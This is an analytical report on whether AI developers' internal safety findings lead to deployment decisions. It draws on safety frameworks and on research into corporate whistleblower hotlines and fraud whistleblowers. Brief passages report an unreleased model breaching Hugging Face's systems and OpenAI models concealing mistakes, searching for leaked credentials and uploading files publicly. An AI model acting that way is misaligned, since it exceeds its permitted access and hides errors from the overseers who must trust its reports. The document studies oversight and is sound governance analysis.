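# Whether Internal Safety Findings at AI Developers Lead to Action

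## How a safety finding reaches a release decision

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and, increasingly, during training. They check, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network on its own. The employees who run these tests are often the first to learn of a danger, but executives usually decide what to do about it, and they also have to consider customers, competitors and the schedule. Whether a warning changes the executives' decision depends a good deal on the procedures that determine who must see the test results and who can overrule the person deciding.

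An *internal safety finding* is a test result, incident or reasoned warning about a model's risks that comes from people working for its developer. A *deployment decision* is a decision to release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model, or to use it inside the company. The definition includes internal use because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most large developers connect findings to decisions through a *safety framework*, a set of published rules on which risks the developer tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a *risk threshold*. A risk threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

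### From the test to the board

Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds that a new model can carry out an entire cyberattack against a reasonably well-defended network. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in some detail how such a finding would reach a release decision.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the scores, with notes on how to read them, into a Capabilities Report. In an ordinary company hierarchy, the tester's result would go through a team manager and the head of the safety organisation before reaching the report. The report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as having human experts work on the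 problem by hand. The fictional result fits the framework's description of "High" cyber capability. OpenAI must not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches "Critical", the level above High, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

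A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. Based on this evidence, the advisory group recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes other conditions.

The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. It can also decide without the group's participation, and the framework specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors, which ranks above the executives, may reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

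Directors' power to reverse a decision is of little use if they have not heard of the problem. *Board access* is the ability of safety or risk staff to inform directors without going through the executives whose decisions are in question. When OpenAI announced the framework in 2023, it promised that the advisory group would send its reports to leadership and the board "concurrently" (quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). The 2025 text instead offers the board's committee "visibility into processes" and a right to ask for reports, but directors need some reason to ask for them.

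Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The report, the decision and the colleagues' criticism then go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors, so an employee's written objection reaches the directors only after the decision. However, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases, and a council of senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, sits alongside it.

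Many developers publish less than this about who decides. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and most companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The study graded documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. But the written rule is the only standard an employee has for checking whether a finding reached the people it should have.

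### Where a finding can stop

The first way a finding can fail is that nobody raises it. A tester may distrust the result, assume that someone senior already knows, or fear *retaliation*, which is harm done to someone for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or exclusion. There may also be nobody whose job is to look for risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. If the newspaper is right, some findings would never be made.

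Next, a manager may not pass the finding on, or may pass on a milder version. Companies try to give employees a way to bypass the manager. Some run a *hotline*, a formal telephone or web channel for confidential or anonymous reports. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose among recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer's own conduct, one recipient must be a board member. At OpenAI, any employee may raise a concern about breaches of the framework. A *whistleblower* is an employee who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. A *protected disclosure* is a report that the law forbids the employer to punish. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it contains, and who receives it.

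The decision-maker may reject a safety finding. Even if they accept it, the company may not make the change it promised. Anthropic's policy addresses this second case by committing the company to keep its practices in line with what its Risk Reports describe, "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". The alternative gives the company considerable latitude, since it can let a safeguard lapse and still comply by disclosing the lapse in its next report. However, the policy also states that Anthropic should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

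The losses at each stage multiply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company has 100 serious findings that should each lead to action. Staff raise 80% of them, half of those reach the decision-maker, and half of the findings that reach the decision-maker lead to action. Overall, 20% lead to action (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). The table shows how that share changes if the company perfects one stage and leaves the others unchanged.

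| Invented scenario | Findings raised | Reach the decision-maker | Lead to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Staff raise everything | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Managers pass everything on | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Everything that arrives leads to action | 80 | 40 | 40 |

Raising the reporting rate from 80% to 100% adds five findings to the final count, while raising either later stage from 50% to 100% adds twenty. Bringing a stage up to 100% multiplies the final count by one divided by the stage's old rate, which is 1.25 for reporting and 2 for either later stage. A company that already hears from most of its staff therefore gains little from another campaign urging them to speak up.

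A single count for the last stage also combines two different failures. Of the 40 findings that arrive, the decision-maker might decline to act on 15 and agree to act on 25, but the company might then carry out only 20 of the promised changes. The other five would not be made, even though everyone left the meeting believing the matter was settled.

The stages can affect one another, although the multiplication treats them as independent. Staff who see that warnings lead to no action may stop giving them, so acting on warnings more reliably could also raise the reporting rate. More reporting can also make later stages work less well, if managers have to sort through many weak reports and miss the serious ones. The table is meant to help locate where findings are lost, not to serve as a forecast.

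### What counts as action

A finding leads to action when it causes the developer to delay, restrict or cancel a release, pause a training run, or add a safeguard. OpenAI did the last two in August 2026, after it judged that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and was adding stronger monitoring across development. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and so required stronger safeguards. Later that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If developers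 adopt that rule, a finding could influence the decision to continue training, well before release.

Meetings, new policy documents and public statements do not count as action under the definition. Another round of tests counts only if the release waits for the results.

It is hard to show that a safety finding caused a release decision, because releases also slip for commercial and technical reasons, and a company can present such a delay as caution. OpenAI denied that the Hugging Face breach alone had prompted its August measures, and said it was raising its standards generally because its models were becoming more capable. That may well be true, and it means an outsider cannot tell how much of the change was due to the breach. The useful test is whether the company would have decided differently without the finding, and applying it usually takes documents or witnesses from inside the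 company.

A developer can be right to reject a safety finding, because tests give false alarms and sincere warnings can be mistaken. OpenAI's advisory group may find that a model scored below the warning levels and recommend no further action, which is an acceptable outcome. A rejection is justified when someone with authority to decide received the substance of the finding, answered it with reasons that fit the evidence available at the time, and left a record that others can check. A finding was ignored when the release went ahead and nobody with that authority had answered it. The model's later behavior does not settle whether the finding was handled properly, because the outcome can be good or bad however carefully the decision was made.

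OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to meet its legal duties, requires it to record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. This is roughly the right record to keep. The conditions are the more valuable part, because a worried employee can use them to see what new evidence would reopen the question.

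Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches an "alert threshold", an early warning that it may be nearing a dangerous level, triggers an analysis and a response plan. If Google judges the risks acceptable and the dangerous level still distant, the plan may include updating the alert threshold itself. The update could be a sensible correction to a threshold that triggered too early or a way to suppress a valid warning, and a reader could tell which only from Google's reasoning.

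An executive can accept a finding that a model is dangerous and still release it, arguing that a rival's model already offers the same capability. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows weaker safeguards on this argument if the company does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic can use its Risk Reports to signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high, even when it decides to proceed.

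### Why the public cases mislead

Outsiders learn how safety findings affect release decisions mostly from disputes, leaks and company announcements. This creates severe *selection bias*, meaning that the cases available for study differ systematically from the rest. An employee may have several reasons to call a reporter if the company brushed a warning aside, but none if the warning led to a quiet two-week delay. Outsiders are also unlikely to learn of findings that nobody raised, since these leave almost no trace.

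In the invented example, 20 of the 100 findings led to action, 20 reached the decision-maker but failed there or afterwards, and 60 never reached the decision-maker. Suppose the public hears of one in twenty of the successes, a quarter of the failures at or after the decision-maker, and none of the rest. The public record then holds six cases, five of them failures. A reader would conclude that decision-makers disregard five findings in six, when half of the findings that reach them lead to action. The reader would also miss the largest loss, the 60 findings that stopped lower down, and would probably recommend the wrong fix.

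Developers' announcements bias the public record in the opposite direction, since a company has good reason to publicise a pause that makes it look careful. Nobody can tell from that record which bias is stronger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and listed safety practices and testing before release among the subjects on which outsiders lack information. It proposed legal protection for whistleblowers and for *outside evaluators*, who independently test a developer's models or examine its safety claims.

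Even voluntary disclosure comes late. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), published in September 2026, describes cases in which OpenAI's models had concealed mistakes, searched for leaked credentials or uploaded files to public websites. The earliest dated from October 2025, so any count of known incidents would have missed it for most of a year. OpenAI introduced a faster procedure at the same time. Any employee may now flag a suspected incident, and the company aims to publish clear cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no such deadline. Employees who think an incident should be made public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The procedure should make more incidents public, though OpenAI still decides which ones to publish.

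A fair estimate of how often safety findings lead to action would require a count of all findings, including those that led to no action. AI developers have parts of such a count. Anthropic's board, for example, is due a quarterly update on reports of possible breaches of the company's policy, whether or not an investigation confirmed them. Outsiders have no comparable data on AI developers. They have much more data on fraud and other misconduct at ordinary companies, because researchers have been able to study employers' logs of large numbers of employee reports.

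## Two million hotline reports at American public companies

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed in the United States have had to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report concerns about accounting. Most large companies pay an outside firm to run this hotline, and the largest vendor, NAVEX Global, holds the reports from thousands of clients. Its logs include complaints that managers rejected or that led to nothing, but not problems that employees never reported.

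### What employees report and what managers do with it

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), accounting professors Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million hotline reports from over 1,000 listed American companies. NAVEX let them see coded fields, such as the type of complaint, how the employee learned of the problem and how the review ended, but not what the employee wrote.

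Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports. Business integrity, which covers bribery and falsified records, accounted for 15.7%, misuse of company property for 11.8% and workplace safety for 8.1%. Accounting, the subject for which Congress had required the hotlines, made up 0.7%.

The researchers measured how actively a company used its hotline in three ways: how many reports it received relative to its workforce, how much of the form employees filled in, and how often managers opened each report. Managers opened a report about 11 times on average before closing it, according to NAVEX's *Strength in Numbers* (2018), a white paper on an early draft of the study. This figure makes it unlikely that most companies leave their reports unread. It is weaker evidence that companies act on them, since many people can open a report without any of them making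 a decision.

The most recent figures on outcomes come from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 to 4,052 organisations, including private companies and government bodies. The median organisation substantiated 44% of its reports, meaning that its own review upheld the allegation. The median case took 28 days to close, up from 21 a year earlier. Organisations upheld only 16% of complaints about retaliation. The rejected reports include false alarms, true complaints that nobody could prove, and perhaps some that the organisation preferred not to confirm, but the logs don't record how many fall into each group.

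### Whether reports prevent lawsuits

Companies whose employees filed more reports later faced fewer government fines and material lawsuits (those large enough to matter to investors), and the amounts were lower, according to the published article. The percentages usually cited with this finding come from an October 2018 draft, which the two professors summarised in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In that draft, a rise of one standard deviation in hotline use went with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. Over a single year, the figures were 3.9% and 8.9%. If hotline use followed a bell curve, a rise of that size would move an average company past about a third of all companies. With the same rise, a company that would otherwise expect 15 material lawsuits in three years would expect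 about 14.

The abstract of the 2020 article repeats none of these percentages, and the analysis changed after the draft. The draft covered just over 900 companies and used all three measures of activity, while the article covers more companies, relates lawsuits to the number of reports, and includes fines. The one-year estimates also varied, and Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives them as 3.8% and 9.1%. The direction of the result was the same after peer review, but 6.9% and 20.4% should be cited as draft estimates.

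Stubben and Welch think the hotline alerts managers to problems early enough to fix them before anyone sues. They point out that the companies with the most reports had fewer lawsuits, which is a good answer to directors who take a busy hotline as a sign of widespread wrongdoing. This pattern does not show that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both invite reports and break fewer laws.

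The researchers' results make that alternative plausible. In the 2018 draft, the heavier users of hotlines were more profitable, and companies with weaker governance or signs of manipulated earnings used them less. The regressions adjusted for characteristics that affect the risk of being sued, such as company size. They also compared hotline use in one year with lawsuits in later years, which makes it less likely that the lawsuits caused the reports. But a company with honest managers this year will probably have them next year too, and statistical controls remove only measured differences, while a chief executive's willingness to hear bad news is hard to measure.

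Companies with more hotline reports could have fewer lawsuits even if hotlines prevent none. Suppose careful companies average 15 reports per 1,000 employees and 9 lawsuits, careless ones average 5 reports and 11 lawsuits, and within each group the number of reports doesn't affect the number of lawsuits. Pooling the two groups would still show that more reports go with fewer lawsuits. A vendor could test whether reporting reduces lawsuits by promoting the hotline at a random half of a client's sites and comparing later legal claims. Until someone does, the early-warning explanation is reasonable but unproven. Every company in the data already had a hotline, so the data can only compare heavier use with lighter use.

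NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an interest in the result. In its white paper, NAVEX promises a return on investment, concludes that more internal reporting "is always better", and lists fewer complaints to outside regulators among the benefits, although the researchers' summary reports no association with those complaints. The writer NAVEX paid to draft the white paper discloses the payment in Radical Compliance's *Holy Grail*, and adds that the researchers received data but no money from the company, that Welch had proposed the project, and that the findings are only correlations. Nothing here suggests that NAVEX shaped the analysis, but it controls the data, so other researchers need its permission to check the work.

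There is also some reason to doubt the advice to treat the number of reports as a performance measure, because managers can push the number up or down. Stubben and Welch, in *The Vital Report that Directors are Overlooking*, mention boards that tried to drive it toward zero. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, write that managers who dislike reports have ignored them or changed the hotline's telephone number. A company that rewards managers for a high count could just as easily collect trivial complaints.

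### A test with four messages

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School studied hotlines by contacting them. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, reported that a fifth of nearly 250 companies had some fault that hindered reporting and that about a tenth did not respond in a timely manner. An earlier version of the study describes the method in more detail. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and mid-sized American ones and wrote four messages to send to them:

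- A city council member who votes on zoning wants to borrow the company's parking lot for an event at his child's school.
- A supervisor wants to hold back invoices until the next quarter.
- A colleague appears in a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally.
- An employee who does not drink for religious reasons is losing clients to colleagues who do.

Each message asked what the writer should do, so a company that ignored it would be easy to spot. Soltes sent the messages in random order over two months, using each company's web form or, if it had none, e-mail. He gave up on telephone reports after a trial because operators wrote down the same story very differently, but he still called the telephone lines to check that someone would take a report.

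Soltes found 53 faults at 49 companies. He could not test another 19 companies because they kept their hotline details behind a login or similar barrier. Of the faults, 43 were on the web, five in e-mail and five on the telephone. The most common, with 20 cases, was a link to the vendor's general website, where an employee could not find the right form. Soltes classified 16 of the 53 faults as effectively blocking the channel, for example a disconnected line or an address that returned every message. One mailbox described as anonymous accepted mail only from company accounts. Many companies offered both a telephone line and a web form, so an employee who met a fault in one might still be able to use the other, although a frightened employee might give up after the first failure.

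Companies usually answered the inquiries that reached them. Of 638 inquiries, 64 received no reply within two weeks or were closed without one, and the average response took 4.7 days. Soltes concluded that the common charge that companies set up hotlines only for legal cover was overstated. His sample is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, since large companies are more likely to have dedicated compliance staff. He also did not follow up after the replies, which are only the start of an investigation. He quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home-security company, who wrote that before 2014 the hotline received over 100 fraud allegations a year and nobody there adequately investigated them. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to one scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. If ADT had acted on the first call, it might have lost only $7,000.

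The content of the replies varied more than their speed. Most companies asked for further details about the parking lot, but 46 gave a definite answer based on the facts supplied. Of those, 52% approved the loan and the rest forbade it. Some companies called the delayed invoices a form of fraud, while others considered them ordinary cash management. Two referred the writer to human resources. Company characteristics explained little of this variation, and Soltes suspected that the outcome depended more on the people and procedures handling the message.

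His figures are also relevant to the doubt about lawsuits. Thirty-three of the 250 companies discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct, and the estimated likelihood of doing so rose from 10% to 17% as a company's recent violations rose from one to three. If such discouragement works, companies that break more rules will receive fewer reports, which would produce part of Stubben and Welch's correlation even if reports didn't serve as early warnings. However, faulty channels were more common at companies with a lower predicted risk of weak financial controls, perhaps because few people there had tried to use them.

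### Which reports managers believe

One of Soltes's results suggests that making a particular person responsible helps. When a named individual signed the reply about the invoices, the likelihood that the company called the matter serious rose from 4% to 18%. The signature may not be the cause, since a company that is already worried might give the case to someone senior who signs letters. Still, naming the person who must answer a warning takes very little effort.

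Managers were also more likely to substantiate a report based on what the employee had heard from others than a firsthand one. Stubben and Welch put the difference at 47.7% in *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) used reports from the same years but found that managers were nearly twice as likely to substantiate secondhand reports, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. It also reported that managers claim to do the opposite.

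Firsthand and secondhand reports often concern different things. An employee may report a broken thermostat in their own office but will rarely report someone else's, whereas they may well pass on a suspicion that a colleague is embezzling money. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) added a series of experiments to the hotline data to test whether anything besides subject matter played a role. Managers suspected people who reported their own experience of acting from self-interest, and assumed that people pass on only legitimate concerns. This makes the 47.7% harder to interpret, because the managers who find secondhand reports more credible also decide whether to substantiate them. A higher rate could reflect greater accuracy, greater trust or both.

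Welch and Stubben found that reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers explained that some employees write a vague first message to see who replies, and tell the full story only in conversation. A company that ranks reports by how complete they look will put these employees' reports last.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most hotline complaints allege that someone broke a rule. An investigator can interview witnesses, read invoices and compare the conduct with the rule. A tester who warns that a model could help a novice make a pathogen is often making a forecast. Competent colleagues may read the same test results differently, and there may be no broken rule to investigate. The channels at OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier are mainly for reporting breaches of the company's own policy, such as a team skipping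 a required test. An employee who thinks the company followed its safety framework but is still about to release a dangerous model has no breach to report.

The parking-lot message is the closest to a safety finding in this evidence because it called for a judgment about something that had not yet happened. Companies answered it about as promptly as the other messages but disagreed about what to do. AI developers can expect similar results from a hotline, which can get a disputed forecast to someone quickly without making that person competent to judge it.

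Hotline staff would also get little practice. NAVEX recorded about 16 reports a year per 1,000 employees at the end of the study period, and accounting made up 0.7% of the total. At those rates, a company of 1,000 people would receive an accounting report roughly once in nine years. Warnings about model evaluations could be just as rare, and harder for a lawyer or personnel manager to assess. The typical 28 days to close a case would be too slow if a model's release were a week away.

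Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of success here. They are common enough across 1,000 companies for researchers to count, but the catastrophes that safety frameworks address may never have happened, so a developer can ignore good warnings for years and still have a clean record. The law now requires some AI developers to run anonymous reporting channels, and Soltes's method can test these more directly. A developer could submit a realistic but disputed test result through its own channel, then record how long it took to reach someone qualified to assess it and whether that person could delay the release.

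## What happened to employees who reported fraud

Hotline logs record how a company closed a report, but not what happened to the employee who filed it. Researchers have reconstructed this from interviews, court files and public records, mostly for people who sued under the False Claims Act. This 1863 US law prohibits submitting false claims for payment to the federal government. It also allows *qui tam suits*, in which a private person sues over such fraud on the government's behalf and keeps a share of any money recovered.

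The whistleblower files a complaint that the court keeps under seal so that the Justice Department can investigate without alerting the company. The department decides whether to join the suit. If it joins and the suit succeeds, the whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, the whistleblower may continue alone and receive up to 30% of any recovery, but such suits rarely recover much. A company that loses must pay three times the government's loss plus a penalty for every false claim.

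### Twenty-six people who sued drug companies

*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) draws on interviews with 26 of the 42 whistleblowers identified in 17 suits that drug companies settled between January 2001 and March 2009. Most of the suits alleged that a company had misreported its prices, paid doctors to prescribe its drugs or promoted drugs for uses that regulators had not approved. A few also concerned safety. One alleged that Cell Therapeutics had suppressed data about a dangerous side effect of its drug Trisenox.

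Twenty-two of the 26 whistleblowers worked for the company they sued. Sixteen of these insiders came across the conduct after joining a new company or being promoted, when practices their colleagues took for granted were still new to them. Eighteen first tried to fix the problem internally. One went to a department head and two national directors, then to an executive vice president, and finally to the chief executive, the chief medical officer and the president. These executives had the authority to act, but the employee still ended up in court. Managers assured four insiders that the conduct was legal. They rejected the complaints of 12 and ordered them to do as they were told.

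Eighteen of the 22 insiders reported pressure from the company in response to their complaints. Five lost their jobs, and five said the company had kept them from working elsewhere. Some companies changed a person's duties so that sales targets became impossible to meet, which gave managers a pretext for dismissal. Four insiders said they were offered inducements to stay silent, such as a promotion. After the settlements, only two insiders still worked in the drug industry, while none of the four outsiders had changed jobs. The court's seal did little to hide some insiders' identities, because their earlier internal complaints had made them the obvious suspects.

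All 26 insiders received payments, which ranged from $100,000 to $42 million after lawyers' fees and taxes, with a median of $3 million. Their cases took an average of 4.9 years from filing to closure. At least eight described the financial consequences as devastating, and one lost two houses and a retirement account. Most thought the payment was small compared with the time they spent and the damage to their careers, but 22 still felt that what they had done was important.

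Lawyers who defend drug companies criticized the study on the Drug and Device Law Blog. They complained that the sample held "not even an unsuccessful whistleblower", and noted that the lead author had been an expert witness against Merck in the litigation over its painkiller Vioxx. All 26 whistleblowers said that the reward had not motivated them, and the lawyers argued that if that was true, the government was paying out millions for nothing. The researchers concede that people may give flattering answers about their motives. But a reward can matter to someone who did not set out to earn it, because it helps to cover legal fees and several years of lost salary. Only six of the 26 had intended to bring a qui tam suit. Some of the others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work.

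The study's sample is biased in two ways. It leaves out people who sued and lost, who presumably fared worse, as Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge, so the payments are far above what a typical whistleblower can expect. It also leaves out employees whose internal complaints worked, since they had nothing to sue over. The 12 rejected complaints therefore don't show how often drug companies reject complaints, but they are better evidence of how managers behave once they have decided to reject one.

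### What larger rewards changed

A much larger study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), includes the suits that failed. It covers 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012, with court papers for 1,926 of them. Fewer than 30% of the suits ended in a settlement.

They wanted to know whether more money brings more people forward, which is hard to test because the same law applies across the country. However, each federal appeals court interprets the law for the trial courts in its own region, and three rulings raised what a whistleblower in one region could expect to gain:

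- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that the Justice Department could not block a settlement in a suit it had declined to join. This left the whistleblower freer to bargain with the company.
- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit ruled that the original complaint did not limit the damages, so a whistleblower could raise the claim as evidence came in.
- The Seventh Circuit, on an appeal filed in 2007, allowed penalties far larger than the government's actual loss.

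The researchers compared the change in the affected courts with the change over the same years in courts that the rulings did not bind. Suppose suits rose by 10% in the affected courts and by 3% elsewhere. Suits would presumably have risen by 3% anyway, so the estimated effect of the ruling is the remaining seven percentage points. The comparison is reasonably fair because judges on randomly chosen panels, rather than whistleblowers or companies, decided which regions changed. The number of suits elsewhere did not fall, which suggests that whistleblowers did not skew the comparison by moving their suits to the more generous courts.

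Larger rewards brought 6.9% more suits. The evidence suggests that the extra suits had merit, contrary to what critics of rewards predict. In the affected courts, the Justice Department investigated suits for 36.5% longer and joined a somewhat larger share of them, and more suits settled. The settlements are a better sign of quality than the longer investigations, which could also reflect a backlog.

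Dey and colleagues found no sign of another effect critics expect, that employees hoping for a reward would skip their managers and go straight to the government. The study's margin of error is wide enough to include a fall in internal reporting of about 1.5 percentage points, but not a large one.

### How many employees told the company first

The first public version of this research, a draft from November 2019, was less favorable to whistleblowers. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) wrote that whistleblowers had reported internally in only 50% of cases before contacting the authorities. They were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to open an investigation and more likely to retaliate. These are draft results, but they fit the 2018 draft by Stubben and Welch, in which companies with weaker governance made less use of their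 hotlines. Employees who said nothing to a manager may have correctly expected inaction or retaliation.

The true share of whistleblowers who first reported internally is probably well above 50%. The share was higher among the insiders at the drug companies (18 of 22) and among people who received a 2016 award from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets (about 80%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, 2018). The method of counting is a more likely cause of the gap than the fact that both higher figures come from people who won. Dey and colleagues counted an internal report only if the complaint described one unambiguously, and a lawyer drafting a fraud complaint does not need to list every conversation with a manager. Looking only at winners probably does not explain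 the gap, because suits in the published study that began with an internal report settled slightly less often (25%) than those that did not (30%), so a sample of winners should contain fewer internal reporters.

Employees who spoke up internally mostly went to a direct supervisor (38%) or to top management (34%). Only 2% to 4% used a hotline. This could mean that hotlines resolve most problems before anyone sues, that many hotlines don't work, as Soltes found, or that private companies often don't have one.

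The complaints of 897 employees who had reported internally also describe how their companies responded. In 60% of the allegations the company ignored the report, in 10% it tried to cover the problem up, and in 6% it opened an investigation. The company fired the employee in 37% of cases, harassed them in 16% and threatened them in 10%. In about a fifth of cases it did not retaliate. These are only the employees' accounts, which would omit any investigation they never heard about. Like the drug-company interviews, the sample leaves out employees whose companies fixed the problem, since they did not sue.

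### Careers and income afterwards

Dey and colleagues traced the later careers of 89 whistleblowers through a professional networking site. The average gap before the next job was 1.1 years. That job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. About eight years after the suit, 58% held a job at least as good as the one they had left, and 42% worked in a different industry. These outcomes are much milder than those the drug-company insiders described. Some of the difference may come from the sample, because people who never found decent work again have less reason to keep a public career profile.

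The researchers searched public records on up to 1,168 whistleblowers for financial and social effects. The best-known result, a loss of income, comes from a much smaller group of 86 whistleblowers at listed companies. The researchers matched each one with a colleague of similar age and position at the same company, then compared the two groups before and after the suit. The whistleblowers' annual income fell by 7.3% to 8.6% relative to their colleagues', or about $5,500 to $6,500, and was still lower ten years later. Creditors' claims against them became more common in the first year, but bankruptcy, divorce and traffic offences did not.

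"Income" here means the median income of the neighbourhood where the person lived. The data would show no loss for a whistleblower who lost a salary but stayed in the same home, so the true fall in earnings may be larger. The records also don't cover depression or anxiety, though half of the 26 drug-company whistleblowers reported health problems from stress. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos add that rank-and-file employees bore most of the costs.

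They compare these losses with an expected reward of about $140,000, which is the chance of a settlement (18.5%) times the average settlement ($3.8 million) times the whistleblower's usual share (20%). On average, the reward more than covers an income loss of $6,500 a year for ten years ($65,000) plus a year's pay for the time out of work (about $50,000). But on these figures more than four in five suits bring the whistleblower nothing, so most whistleblowers end up worse off. In the other suits, the reward arrives about four years after filing, and lawyers' fees and tax come out of it.

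### Two laws and two court cases

Employees who report fraud against shareholders rely on different laws. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the hotline requirement, after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. Both forbid retaliation, but their terms differ greatly.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Who must receive the report | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC |
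| Where the employee takes a retaliation claim | The Labor Department first, then possibly court | Federal court |
| Time limit | 180 days | Six years in most cases |
| Back pay | The amount lost, with interest | Double the amount lost, with interest |
| Reward for the information | None | 10% to 30% of the penalties collected |

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018) on the difference in the first row. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data centre owner Digital Realty, said the company fired him shortly after he told senior management about suspected breaches of securities law. He had not told the SEC. He had also missed the 180-day deadline for relief under Sarbanes-Oxley, and he sued for retaliation under Dodd-Frank.

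Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Somers argued that this definition applied only to rewards, and the SEC's own rule also protected people who reported internally. But the justices unanimously held that the definition covered the whole section, which Congress had written to get people to talk to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager therefore has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, while one who also tells the SEC has full protection, even if the company retaliates only over the conversation with the manager.

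Stephen Kohn, then director of the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, said the ruling could harm over 90% of corporate fraud retaliation cases. His estimate reflects how many employees go to their managers first, but it doesn't account for the protection Sarbanes-Oxley still gives them if they file in time. The ruling still creates a poor incentive. A well-advised employee will now write to the SEC before or soon after speaking to a manager, even though the manager could often fix the problem fastest.

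Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, and Trevor Murray's case shows how much an employee must go through to use it. Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS who wrote reports for clients on mortgage-backed securities, which SEC rules required him to certify as independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted. UBS fired him about a month after the second conversation, despite a recent strong review.

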